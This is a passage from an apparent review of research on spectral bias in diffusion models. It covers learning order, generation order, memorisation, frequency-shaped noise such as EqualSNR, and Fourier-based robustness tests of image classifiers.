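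Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. Sharing weights does not by itself remove the learning order. If the filter is as wide as the image and wraps around at the edges, its modes are exactly the Fourier waves, and each wave converges at a rate of 2Nη(σ² + P(f)), where N is the number of positions and P(f) is the power at frequency f. Sharing multiplies every wave's rate by the same factor, N.

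Small filters do change it. A symmetrical filter three pixels wide, applied to a single row of N pixels, multiplies a wave of frequency f by

a + 2b · cos(2πf/N),

where a is the central weight and b the weight on either side. These two numbers determine what happens to every frequency in the row. Training cannot correct the lowest wave without also changing its neighbours, so many waves have to improve or get worse together.

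Wang and Pehlevan simulated linear denoisers with filters of different widths, using the statistics of 32-pixel face photographs. Before training, such a model gives all modes similar variance, so modes with a higher target variance must rise during training and the rest must fall. With filters 25 pixels wide, a rising mode with a tenth of another's variance took about twice as long to emerge. This difference disappeared with 7-pixel filters and reversed with 3-pixel filters, where the weaker mode emerged in about a third of the time. The falling modes kept their order at all widths, although the ordering weakened. Even the widest filter gave exponents of only 0.3 to 0.4, well below 1, so filter size is not the only thing that weakens the law. The starting weights also matter in these simulations.

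### Tests on trained networks

To test the theory on real networks, Wang and Pehlevan computed the covariance modes of a dataset, trained a diffusion model on it and generated images at intervals during training. For each mode, they recorded the step at which the generated variance first reached the geometric mean of its starting and final values. They left out modes that started within a factor of two of their target, because their timing is unreliable.

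Comparing each mode with its own start and end values avoids a misreading that *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) describes for networks trained to solve a physics equation. The true solution has very little high-frequency content, so even a small remaining error is large relative to it. The network then appears to neglect high frequencies even though it learned them no more slowly than low ones.

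In the table, α is the exponent in τ ∝ λ^(−α). The fully connected networks link every pixel to every unit of the next layer. A U-Net is a convolutional network that processes the image at successively lower resolutions, then at successively higher ones until it returns to full size, with shortcut connections between the two halves. All of these models used the loss weighting of EDM, a common diffusion framework.

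| Network | Training data | Exponent α | Time for a mode with a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 256 dimensions | 1.08 | 12 times as long |
| Fully connected | Gaussian, 512 dimensions | 1.05 rising, 1.13 falling | 11 and 13 times as long |
| Fully connected | Faces, 32 pixels | 0.48 rising, 0.35 falling | 3 and 2.2 times as long |
| Convolutional U-Net | Faces, 32 pixels | About 0 | About the same |

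On Gaussian data, the linear theory is quantitatively accurate even for a network that breaks most of its assumptions by being deep and nonlinear and using one set of weights for all noise levels. The learning order is weaker on faces but still clear, and similar results on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and animal faces support it. In the face experiment, variance had to rise in 57 modes and fall in 2,914, so learning fine detail mostly meant removing excess variance. Early samples therefore showed facial contours under heavy noise, rather than the smooth, blurred faces that "coarse structure first" might suggest.

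The U-Net behaved differently on the same faces. Its early samples consisted of small patches, each coherent in itself, with no facial outline. Wang and Pehlevan compare these patches to the Ising model, a physicist's model of a magnet in which neighbouring atoms tend to align. All the rising modes rose together, and the falling modes fell together somewhat later. The rising modes are the ones with high target variance, so high-variance modes still settled first, but within each group variance made almost no difference to timing. Wang and Pehlevan also looked for a learning order within patches cut from the generated images. They found some evidence of one for handwritten digits, but the effect was not always robust.

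They attribute the exception mainly to locality, for the reason the three-pixel filter illustrates. They support this with the finding that a linear filter acting on small patches approximates the U-Net well early in training. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), Kamb and Ganguli also found local behaviour in fully trained convolutional models, where each output pixel responds mainly to a limited area around it. The size of that area changes with the noise level.

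A second factor appears to be the number of channels, meaning the number of filters in each layer. In another experiment, Wang and Pehlevan trained convolutional denoisers with between 4 and 256 channels and between one and five layers. Networks with 4 channels learned slowly and in a clear order, from high-variance modes to low-variance ones, while networks with 128 channels learned all the modes almost at once. Depth made little difference. The narrow networks are closer to the linear theory, which in effect assumes as many channels as the image has (three for a colour picture).

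This comparison changed the networks' width and depth but not their filter size. Narrow networks with small filters still showed a learning order, so small filters cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence that filter size matters comes from the linear simulation. Wang and Pehlevan leave a full theory of how U-Nets learn to future work.

The convolutional U-Nets in these tests thus do not learn coarse structure first. They still generate coarse structure before fine detail, because generation order depends on the trained denoiser and not on the order in which it learned. Anyone who wants to explain a classifier's robustness by learning order would first need to show that the diffusion model in question has a learning order.

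### Local features and simple statistics

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues found almost the opposite of the expected order. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025), they trained a U-Net on 64-pixel ImageNet photographs, using attention layers to let distant parts of the picture influence each other. The first samples showed textures, followed by broader areas of colour and vague structures. After about 10,000 steps the model produced parts of objects that did not fit together, and coherent scenes came last.

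Favero and colleagues passed generated and real images through a ResNet-18 classifier and compared its activations layer by layer. During training, the activations of the early layers, which respond to small local features, were the first to stop differing between the two sets, and the deeper layers followed in sequence. Favero and colleagues explain this order with an artificial grammar in which small parts combine into larger ones according to fixed rules. If each symbol can be written in m different ways, the model needs on the order of m^(ℓ+1) examples to learn the rules at level ℓ, so each further level multiplies the requirement by m. A text diffusion model likewise produced plausible short word sequences before longer coherent passages.

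Their measurement does not separate spatial frequencies. A local feature can contain a patch of even colour, and a deep layer of a classifier responds to kinds of objects, which cannot be read from a power spectrum. Even so, the result agrees with the coherent patches that Wang and Pehlevan saw in their U-Net, and it makes it hard to defend a general rule that diffusion models learn layout first.

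Convolutional models do learn simple things first in another sense, in that they learn the mean and covariance of the images before edges or object shapes. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on real photographs and on random Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, the U-Net denoised both equally well, so it had not yet learned to use edges or object shapes, which only the photographs contain. After that, it denoised the photographs better. The same sequence appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits.

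Bardone and colleagues proved that such an order exists in a simplified model, where one direction in the data stands out by its variance and another only by its non-Gaussian shape. A small denoiser learns the first direction from a number of examples roughly proportional to the dimension d. Learning the second can take more than d³ examples, but it becomes almost as easy as learning the first when the two directions are statistically linked. In photographs, the high-variance direction would resemble a broad wave and the non-Gaussian one a localised edge detector.

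In this order, a model learns simple statistics before complex ones, but it need not learn some frequencies before others. The covariance describes the variance of fine waves as well as coarse ones. A U-Net could therefore learn the right variance for all frequencies at about the same time, as in Wang and Pehlevan's experiment, and only later learn how waves of different frequencies line up to form an edge. That would also fit the late appearance of coherent objects in Favero and colleagues' samples.

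*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie et al., 2023) analysed trained U-Net denoisers by finding the directions along which small changes to the input survive in the output. Like the Wiener filter, the denoisers shrink some directions more than others, but their directions change from image to image. They are ripples that follow the contours of the image and fill its even areas. The networks used such ripples even on artificial data for which they were not the best choice, which suggests that the preference comes partly from the network. The study examined only fully trained networks, so it does not show the order in which the ripples appear. Measuring learning with one fixed set of modes for the whole dataset has a limit, because a trained U-Net does not work in those modes.

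### Early stopping and memorisation

A diffusion model trained for too long eventually starts to reproduce its training images if the training set is small enough for the network's capacity. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when this happens for U-Nets trained on 32-pixel greyscale portraits from CelebA. Image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of portraits. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 portraits and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points gives good images that are not copies.

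Bonnaire and colleagues link this delay to the spectral bias of neural networks, where "frequency" again refers to the function the network learns. A denoiser that has memorised its training set pulls each noisy image towards the nearest training picture, so its output changes abruptly where two training pictures are equally near. The network first learns a smoother function, which generalises. Both kinds of denoiser have to reproduce coarse and fine image detail, so the delay doesn't show which kind of detail the model learns first.

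Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, traced the delay to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks the kernel stays fixed, and the network learns the kernel's modes in descending order of their eigenvalues. For a class of kernels that includes those of fully connected networks, they show that the large eigenvalues are proportional to σ² + λ, the same sum that sets the speed of learning in Wang and Pehlevan's linear denoiser. A separate group of much smaller eigenvalues corresponds to the noise around individual training images, and learning these modes produces memorisation. When they penalised the small eigenvalues while training a U-Net on 256 portraits, it generated no copies of them over 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its images were copies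 without the penalty.

One experiment by Urfin and colleagues supports a coarse-to-fine learning order in a convolutional network. They calculated the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network for CelebA and kept only its largest modes, which approximates stopping the training early. The generated faces were blurry with few modes and sharpened as more were added. In Wang and Pehlevan's U-Net, by contrast, patches appeared first. The fixed kernel may explain the difference, since a practical U-Net changes its internal features during training, but the architectures also differ. Urfin and colleagues also did not measure the sharpening by frequency.

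### Transformers and latent spaces

Many recent image generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. This network has no small filters that couple frequencies, so Wang and Pehlevan's locality explanation does not directly apply to it. The available studies of its training track properties other than frequency.

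Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion transformers on artificial images of 36 black or white pixels. They divided each image into groups of G pixels, each containing an even number of pixels of one colour. The model followed this rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. It did not learn the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps. In groups of three or more, any two pixels are uncorrelated, so all covariance modes have the same variance and the 1/λ law predicts no order of learning. The longer delay for larger groups must therefore come from the complexity of the rule. Memorisation began at about the same time for every group size. That time grew almost in proportion to the number of training images, as it did in the U-Nets of Bonnaire and colleagues.

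Transformers that generate pictures from text also learn in a regular sequence. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the models first got the colours in the prompt right, then the shapes, then the pairing of colours with shapes, and finally the objects' relative positions. Position is part of the layout, but the test measured whether the picture matched the prompt. A model could place objects in realistic positions early in training without following the prompt's instructions about where to put them.

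Frequency may also describe transformers less naturally than U-Nets. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) examines networks' preferences before training and finds wave-like patterns in convolutional U-Nets but apparently not in diffusion transformers. *DiP* (2025), however, argues that a transformer working directly on pixels fits low frequencies well and high frequencies poorly, and adds a separate component to refine the detail. It derives this from what the transformer can represent, assuming that high-frequency modes have much lower variance, and does not measure when the transformer learns low or high frequencies.

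For models that work in a latent space, there is some evidence about the spectrum but little about the order in which frequencies are learned. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports that the latent representations of current image and video models also have power spectra that fall with frequency. If the 1/λ law held for such a model, it would learn the low latent frequencies first, but these need not be the low frequencies of the picture. In *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025), blurred pictures went through an encoder, the network that turns a picture into its latent representation. Reducing the blur slightly restored a narrow band of fairly low frequencies in the picture. This clearly strengthened the high frequencies of the latent representation and left its low ones about the same.

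Wang and Pehlevan's work on channels implies that a U-Net should learn the modes of older latent spaces at nearly the same time, because these spaces have about 4 channels, far fewer than the network. Some newer latent spaces have 64 to 128 channels, or even 768, which is comparable to the network's width. The linear theory should describe models trained on these spaces better, and they might again learn high-variance modes before low-variance ones. Wang and Pehlevan raise this possibility but do not test it.

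## Measurements and experiments on generation order

The Gaussian theory predicts the order in which frequencies appear in a denoiser's estimates, but it becomes less accurate at low noise, where fine detail forms. Researchers have therefore measured generation order directly in trained networks. These measurements cannot show whether a diffusion model needs this order to produce good images, so researchers have also trained new models using noise with a different spectrum.

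### The progress of each frequency band

Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026), in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, compared the denoiser's estimate at each sampling step with the image that the sampler eventually produced. Their progress index for frequency f at time t is

γ(f, t) = 1 − |X_0(f) − X̂(f, t)|² / |X_0(f)|²,

where X_0 is the Fourier transform of the finished image and X̂ that of the estimate. The index is 1 if the estimate already contains the wave with its final strength and position, and 0 if the wave is still missing. An estimate with the wave in the wrong position can score below 0, and Davidson and colleagues set such values to 0. They sampled without fresh noise, sorted the frequencies into 32 bands and averaged the index over many images.

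The curves for the low bands approach 1 early in sampling, while those for the high bands rise gradually and reach 1 only at the end. Davidson and colleagues measured generation order, and they call this pattern spectral bias.

The Gaussian solution gives similar results. If the estimate contains a share s of a wave's final amplitude, the index is 1 − (1 − s)². For the example spectrum of 100/f² at σ = 1, the index is almost exactly 1 at 1 cycle, 0.91 at 10 cycles and 0.35 at 50 cycles. Because the error is squared, the index is higher than the share of amplitude present, so a wave with 71 per cent of its final amplitude has an index of 0.91.

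Davidson and colleagues also compare their curves with the straight line 1 − t, which is the share of the clean image in the noisy image during training. Because the curves for the low bands rise above this line, they conclude that the sampler's noisy images differ severely from those the network saw in training. This does not follow, because γ describes the denoiser's estimate rather than the noisy image. With Gaussian data and the best denoiser, γ still rises earlier for low frequencies even though the sampler's noisy images match the training distribution at every noise level. The curves therefore confirm the generation order but are not evidence of a fault in the sampler.

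The index also serves as the basis of a new sampling method. Many samplers add fresh white noise at every step. Colored Noise Sampling multiplies the amplitude of that noise in each band by

β(f, t) = √(1 − γ(f, t)) / √(mean of 1 − γ over all frequencies),

which moves noise from finished bands to unfinished ones and keeps the total power the same. If half the frequencies have an index of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the unfinished half receives nine times as much noise power. At the start all bands are unfinished, so the noise is white, and it shifts towards high frequencies as sampling proceeds. The method works with existing networks and needs no retraining.

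Davidson and colleagues measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for image generators. FID compares the mean and covariance of the features that a standard image network extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. On 256-pixel ImageNet images, the method lowered the FID of SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, from 8.26 to 6.27. With guidance, a common technique that strengthens the influence of the class label, FID fell only from 2.06 to 1.98.

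Much of the gain does not depend on timing. In a smaller test with 10,000 images, the FID was 11.82 with white noise and 9.61 with the new method. When Davidson and colleagues ran the noise schedule backwards in time, the FID was 10.50, which retains about 60 per cent of the gain. A constant noise spectrum, set to the schedule's average, did about as well (10.53). Most of the benefit therefore comes from putting more of the noise into high frequencies, regardless of when, so the better images are weaker evidence for the generation order than the curves are.

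### Generation order in latent space

SiT-XL/2 adds and removes noise in a latent space, so the index for this model refers to frequencies of the latent representation. Davidson and colleagues report the same progression from low to high frequencies in this space. This agrees with other researchers' finding that power in latent representations falls as frequency rises.

In *Diffusion Probabilistic Model Made Slim* (2023), Yang, Zhou and colleagues decoded the successive estimates of a pretrained latent diffusion model into pictures, which showed rough structure first and fine detail later. These pictures are examples rather than measurements, but they show the same order as the measured latent frequencies.

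### What a half-finished image already determines

A wave may appear in an early estimate and still change later, so a stricter test is to stop the sampler partway, finish the image several times with different fresh noise and see what the results have in common. Ho and colleagues did this in 2020. According to Falck and colleagues, images that branched off late in sampling shared almost everything except high-frequency detail, while images that branched off early shared only large-scale features. Ho and colleagues called this "conceptual compression". The result matches the Gaussian calculation, in which noise added late changes the texture but hardly affects the layout.

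*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) used the same idea to find out when the kind of object in a picture becomes fixed during generation. The main experiment used EDM, a diffusion model from NVIDIA, trained on CIFAR-10. Khilar generated 320 images, paused each one at 12 noise levels and restarted it 12 times from every pause, for a total of 46,080 restarts. A separate classifier with 98.4 per cent accuracy labelled the results. Khilar counted the kind of object as fixed at a given noise level if, at that level and every lower one, no more than one of the 12 restarts produced a different label from the original.

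The model settled on a vehicle or an animal at about twice the noise level at which it settled on the exact class. The ratio ranged from 1.75 to 2.5, depending on how strictly Khilar defined "settled". Adjacent noise levels in the experiment differed by a factor of about 1.5, so the gap is roughly two steps.

For a perfect model, the share of restarts that end in a class equals the probability of that class given the noisy image, according to the training data. The timing would then depend only on the data and the noise, as generation order does in the Gaussian theory. EDM's commitments closely matched those expected from the data once Khilar corrected for the model producing some classes too often. An older model of the kind introduced by Ho and colleagues committed about 20 per cent too late, so a weaker network can shift the timing.

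The restarts show an order of categories but do not identify the frequencies behind it. Vehicles and animals may differ in their backgrounds, colours and outlines, which low frequencies can carry, whereas telling a cat from a dog may require finer detail. Khilar also trained a classifier on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. Its accuracy was 85 per cent at σ = 0.05, 64 per cent at σ = 1 and 34 per cent at σ = 4. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so some information about the class survives noise that hides most fine detail.

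### Missing detail in finished images

Generated images often have the wrong amount of fine detail, though a sampler that settles fine detail last could still reproduce it perfectly. Davidson and colleagues compared power spectra on ImageNet and found that sampling without fresh noise produced too much power at low frequencies and too little at high ones. Sampling with white noise produced too little power at all frequencies.

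High-frequency errors are worse in small networks. Yang and colleagues trained a latent diffusion model with 274 million parameters on portraits, then a version with fewer channels and 22 million parameters. They compared the average strength of the frequency components in 300 real and 300 generated pictures. The smaller model's error was 2.5 times as large at low frequencies (0.28 against 0.11) and 4.5 times as large at high frequencies (3.35 against 0.75). Its faces had the right overall structure but poor skin and hair texture.

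Yang and colleagues give two reasons. A denoiser must act as a different filter at each noise level, which takes capacity, and training gives little weight to rare patterns. They illustrate the second with a model of one-dimensional waves, 80 per cent of which had 3 cycles and 20 per cent 5 cycles. A network with 64 hidden units had difficulty producing the 5-cycle waves, while one with 1,024 produced both kinds. The 5-cycle waves were also the rarer ones, so the small network's difficulty could be due to rarity alone. Repeating the experiment with more 5-cycle waves than 3-cycle waves would separate the effect of frequency from that of rarity.

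### Why ordinary noise may harm fine detail

Falck and colleagues trace part of the problem to the size of the noise steps. A standard stochastic sampler moves from step t to the less noisy step t − 1 by drawing a random value from a Gaussian distribution. The true distribution of that value is Gaussian only in the limit of infinitely many small steps. With finitely many steps, the Gaussian is a good approximation if each step adds little noise compared with the spread of the data. A step of white noise can therefore be small relative to a strong low-frequency component but large relative to a weak high-frequency one.

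Bayes' rule shows how the approximation fails. For one Fourier coefficient y,

q(y_(t−1) | y_t) = q(y_t | y_(t−1)) · q(y_(t−1)) / q(y_t).

For a given y_t, the first factor on the right is a bell curve in y_(t−1), and the noise of that step sets its width. If the curve is narrow, the data distribution hardly varies across it and the product remains a bell curve, but if the curve is wide, the product takes on the shape of the data distribution.

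Suppose, as in the counterexample that Falck and colleagues prove, that the coefficient is always close to −1 or +1 and the step adds noise of variance 4. If the noisy value is 0.5, the value before the noise was near +1 with probability of about 56 per cent and near −1 with probability of about 44 per cent. This true distribution has two separate peaks, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put much of its probability between them, where the data have almost no values.

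To see whether this happens with photographs, Falck and colleagues estimated the true distribution for CIFAR-10 at the step closest to the clean image and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ for a low frequency and 1.8 × 10⁻² for a high one, almost 60 times as large. Both values are small, but they argue that such errors can build up over many steps.

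These figures compare two frequencies at one step and are only indirectly linked to finished images. For the image experiments, Falck and colleagues used a deterministic sampler, which draws no Gaussian value at each step. They state that a similar property holds for this sampler, but the divergences do not measure its errors.

### EqualSNR

The remedy that Falck and colleagues tested, called EqualSNR, gives the noise the same spectrum as the data. They first measure the variance P(f) of the training images at each frequency. During training, they take the Fourier transform of an image, multiply white noise by √P(f) and mix the two in the usual proportions a_t and s_t. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

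SNR_t(f) = a_t² P(f) / (s_t² P(f)) = a_t² / s_t²,

which no longer depends on f. For Gaussian data, the best linear denoiser then multiplies all waves by the same factor, 1/(1 + σ²), so they all emerge together. The divergences from a Gaussian also became similar, at 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the low frequency and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the high one.

Falck and colleagues trained U-Nets with both kinds of noise on photographs from CIFAR-10 at 32 pixels, CelebA portraits at 64 pixels and churches at 128 pixels. The networks still received and returned pixels, so their architecture was the same. During sampling, each model restored frequencies in a pattern that corresponded to how its noise had destroyed them. The standard models restored low frequencies before high ones, and the EqualSNR models restored all frequencies at the same rate.

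Image quality is hard to compare fairly because the two kinds of noise remove information at different rates. Falck and colleagues matched the average SNR over all frequencies at each step in two ways. In pair A, the standard noise follows its usual schedule and EqualSNR is adjusted to match. In pair B, EqualSNR follows the usual schedule and the standard noise is adjusted. The table gives the FID for 50 and 1,000 sampling steps.

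| Training images | Steps | Pair A: standard | Pair A: EqualSNR | Pair B: standard | Pair B: EqualSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 18.63 | 16.00 | 16.64 | 15.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA | 50 | 10.10 | 9.45 | 12.65 | 12.99 |
| CelebA | 1,000 | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| Churches | 50 | 29.36 | 19.42 | 40.31 | 27.13 |
| Churches | 1,000 | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

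The results are mixed, although Falck and colleagues describe the two methods as on par. With 50 steps, EqualSNR scores better in five of the six comparisons, which fits the idea that standard noise takes steps that are too large for fine detail. With 1,000 steps, the schedule matters as much as the kind of noise. On CelebA, the methods are almost equal in pair A (8.62 and 8.56), but standard noise is far ahead in pair B (6.59 against 10.37). If each method uses its better schedule, they are nearly equal on CIFAR-10 and churches, and standard noise is better on CelebA.

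The scoring software also affects the ranking. Falck and colleagues repeated the evaluation with another implementation of FID, and the near tie on CelebA at 1,000 steps disappeared, with standard noise scoring 1.87 and EqualSNR 2.19. With this implementation, standard noise had the better score on all three datasets in pair B.

Matching the schedules by average SNR also affects the comparison. A few strong coarse waves dominate the average, so at a given step most waves have a higher SNR under EqualSNR than under standard noise. A different matching rule could change the ranking.

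Even so, the EqualSNR models show that diffusion can produce images of broadly similar quality without a low-to-high generation order, at least at sizes of up to 128 pixels. Changing the noise removed the order, so it results from the usual combination of white noise and data whose power falls with frequency. Observing standard models could not have established this, because they all use that combination.

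An EqualSNR model would also be a useful control in robustness research. If a classifier that used one resisted attacks as well as a classifier that used a standard model, a low-to-high generation order could not be the reason for the robustness. Falck and colleagues did not build such a classifier.

### An attempt to reverse the order

Falck and colleagues also tried to make a model generate fine detail first. Their FlippedSNR noise gives the lowest frequency the signal-to-noise ratio that the highest has under standard noise, and vice versa. This noise destroys an image's layout before its texture, so a successful model would have to generate the texture before the layout.

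None of these models learned to generate proper images, although Falck and colleagues tried several schedules, different starting and final noise levels, and 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. They regard the failure as partial evidence that the reverse order is difficult or inefficient, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it impossible.

The failure may have a numerical cause. At the first step of the standard process on CIFAR-10, the SNR was about 40 decibels at the lowest frequencies and 5 decibels at the highest, a ratio of about 3,000 in power. To reverse this ratio, the noise has to offset the difference in the data and then create an equally large one in the opposite direction, so it needs about 10 million times as much power at the lowest frequencies as at the highest. A network that receives pixels would have to detect very faint texture under enormous, gradual variations in brightness.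 It might fail for that reason even if texture-first generation were possible in principle, for example with a network that received each frequency band at a suitable scale.

### Detecting generated images by their fine detail

FID is a weak measure of whether fine detail is accurate, so Falck and colleagues measured it separately with a method that Dzanic and colleagues developed for detecting fake images. For each real or generated CIFAR-10 image, they fitted a power law to the strength of the highest frequencies, which gave two numbers, roughly the level of the spectrum and its slope. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell real images from generated ones using only these numbers.

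| Part of the spectrum | Accuracy on standard samples | Accuracy on EqualSNR samples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 5 per cent | 62.4% | 51.6% |
| Highest 15 per cent | 64.3% | 52.1% |
| Highest 25 per cent | 65.4% | 51.8% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. With groups of 500 real and 500 generated images, a statistical test at the 5 per cent level detected the standard samples in at least 99 of 100 groups. It detected the EqualSNR samples in 10 to 16 groups, more than the 5 expected by chance, so a small difference probably remains. At low frequencies, the classifier's accuracy was close to 50 per cent for both models. A stronger detector using the whole spectrum, or the positions of the waves, might recognise EqualSNR images more often.

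All samples in this test used 1,000 sampling steps, so standard diffusion gets the strength of fine detail wrong even with many steps. This error also matters for classifiers trained on generated images.

The comparison changes both the noise and the loss, so it can't show that the noise alone caused the difference. EqualSNR training divides the squared error at each frequency by P(f), so errors in weak, fine waves count far more than they do in the standard models' loss. Falck and colleagues derive this weighting from the likelihood bound for their noise, but it could improve fine detail on its own. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a large one, they used a similar weighting with ordinary white noise to recover high frequencies. Training a standard model with the EqualSNR weights would show how much the noise itself contributes.

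Falck and colleagues also experimented with artificial 32-pixel images with just under 50 white dots at random positions on black. EqualSNR produced the right number of dots, while standard diffusion produced too many. Falck and colleagues interpret this as an advantage on data where high frequencies dominate, such as astronomical images. However, randomly placed dots have the same variance at every frequency except zero, so EqualSNR noise is almost white here too. Frequency zero is the average brightness, which depends only on the number of dots. That number hardly changes, so the variance at frequency zero is more than twenty times smaller than at the other frequencies. EqualSNR therefore adds little noise to the average brightness and penalises errors in it heavily, which would help the model get the number of dots right. The result may reflect better control of the lowest frequency.

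### Tilting the noise towards one end of the spectrum

Milder changes to the noise mostly preserve the generation order. In *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models Through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025) mixed low-frequency and high-frequency noise in different proportions. They expected a model to learn best the information that the noise removes, because the model has to restore it. To test this, they replaced the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images with noise, so that only the low frequencies carried information. Models trained on these images generated better images when the training used more low-frequency noise.

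Scimeca, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test in *Learning What Matters*. They overlaid the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images with noise and found that a tilt towards high-frequency noise helped. Together, the two results support the idea that noise works best at the frequencies that hold the information.

On unmodified images, the effects are smaller. Jiralerspong and colleagues tried nine mixtures on five datasets. The equal mixture, ordinary white noise, was best for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Other mixtures had the best average for sketches, paintings and celebrity portraits, and they call these improvements significant. But for sketches and portraits, the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs. For paintings, the FID fell from 0.162 to 0.135, with a standard error of about 0.013 on each value. (These scores use an earlier layer of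 the image network, so they are much lower than ordinary FID values.) Picking the best of several mixtures also favours runs that scored well by chance.

Scimeca and colleagues report the clearest gain, which they obtained by making the noise amplitude proportional to a power of the frequency. For a latent diffusion transformer on ImageNet, an exponent of −0.04 lowered the FID from 8.68 to 7.55. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the score improved steadily as the exponent went from 0 to −0.04 and became worse at −0.06 and at positive values. For portraits, the best exponent was −0.001, but a real benefit there is hard to explain because this exponent changes the noise power by less than 1 per cent between 1 and 100 cycles.

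These tilts are far too small to stop low frequencies from emerging first in photographs. With an exponent of −0.04, the noise has about 1.4 times as much power at 1 cycle as at 100 cycles, whereas a typical photograph has 10,000 times as much. The improvement must therefore come from a finer adjustment of how long the model spends on each frequency.

### Leaving a band without noise

A more drastic change is to remove all diffusion noise from one frequency band. Jiralerspong and colleagues corrupted images of handwritten digits with noise in a narrow band, then trained diffusion models on them. A standard model reproduced the corruption because it was part of the training data. Models whose diffusion noise skipped that band produced samples that looked much more like clean digits.

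Jiralerspong and colleagues repeated this for eight bands, and the modified noise improved the FID against clean digits each time. The FID fell from 3.47 to 2.51 with damage in the second-highest tenth of the frequency range, and from 3.23 to 2.76 with damage in the second-lowest tenth. The recovery was far from complete, since their models trained on clean digits scored between 0.02 and 0.42.

Scimeca and colleagues, who report the same experiment, show why the model ignores the band. The starting noise contains nothing in the band, and neither does the best possible noise estimate. Their deterministic sampler only combines these two, so the band stays empty in the finished image. This removes both the disturbance and the digits' own content at those frequencies. A real network is also trained on pictures in which the band is intact, but during sampling it receives pictures in which the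 band is empty. The lost content and this mismatch could both account for part of the remaining error, which was smallest for damage at the highest frequencies tested, where digits have little content to lose.

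## Controlled tests of frequency and robustness in ordinary classifiers

Researchers can test the last step of the argument without a diffusion model by changing which spatial frequencies an ordinary classifier relies on and measuring its accuracy on damaged or attacked images. A preference for low frequencies usually improves accuracy on images with noise or blur and reduces it on images with fog. On its own, it adds little protection against adversarial attacks.

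### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, introduced the Fourier heat map, a picture of a classifier's frequency sensitivity. They add a single wave to every test image,

X + r · v · U(i, j),

and record the error rate. Here X is the image and U(i, j) is a wave with i cycles across and j cycles down, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to one. The number v sets the strength of the wave, and r is +1 or −1 at random. Repeating this for every pair (i, j) gives a grid of error rates with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

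On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used v = 4, which changes a typical pixel value by about 32 out of 255 when spread over the 1,024 pixels of one colour channel. This is four times the usual limit for adversarial attacks. But the wave does not depend on the classifier, so the heat map shows average sensitivity to each frequency rather than resistance to an attacker.

Yin and colleagues compared three classifiers: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise (Gaussian augmentation) and one with adversarial training. The ordinary classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the very lowest. When random noise containing only the lowest few frequencies was added, the ordinary classifier had less than half the error rate of the others.

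Ordinary classifiers use fine detail because it helps them classify images. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images filtered to leave only high-frequency detail that is almost invisible to people, and accuracy was still over 50 per cent. With a low-pass filter that left only blobs of colour, accuracy was over 30 per cent. A classifier that ignores either high or low frequencies therefore loses useful information.

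### The trade-off between noise and fog

Yin and colleagues then tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 common corruptions at five levels of severity. They added one classifier with a fixed low-pass filter in front, one with a fixed high-pass filter in front, and one trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations originally chosen for accuracy on clean images. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the severities.

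| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 65 | 88 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 95 |
| Lower contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 68 | 86 |

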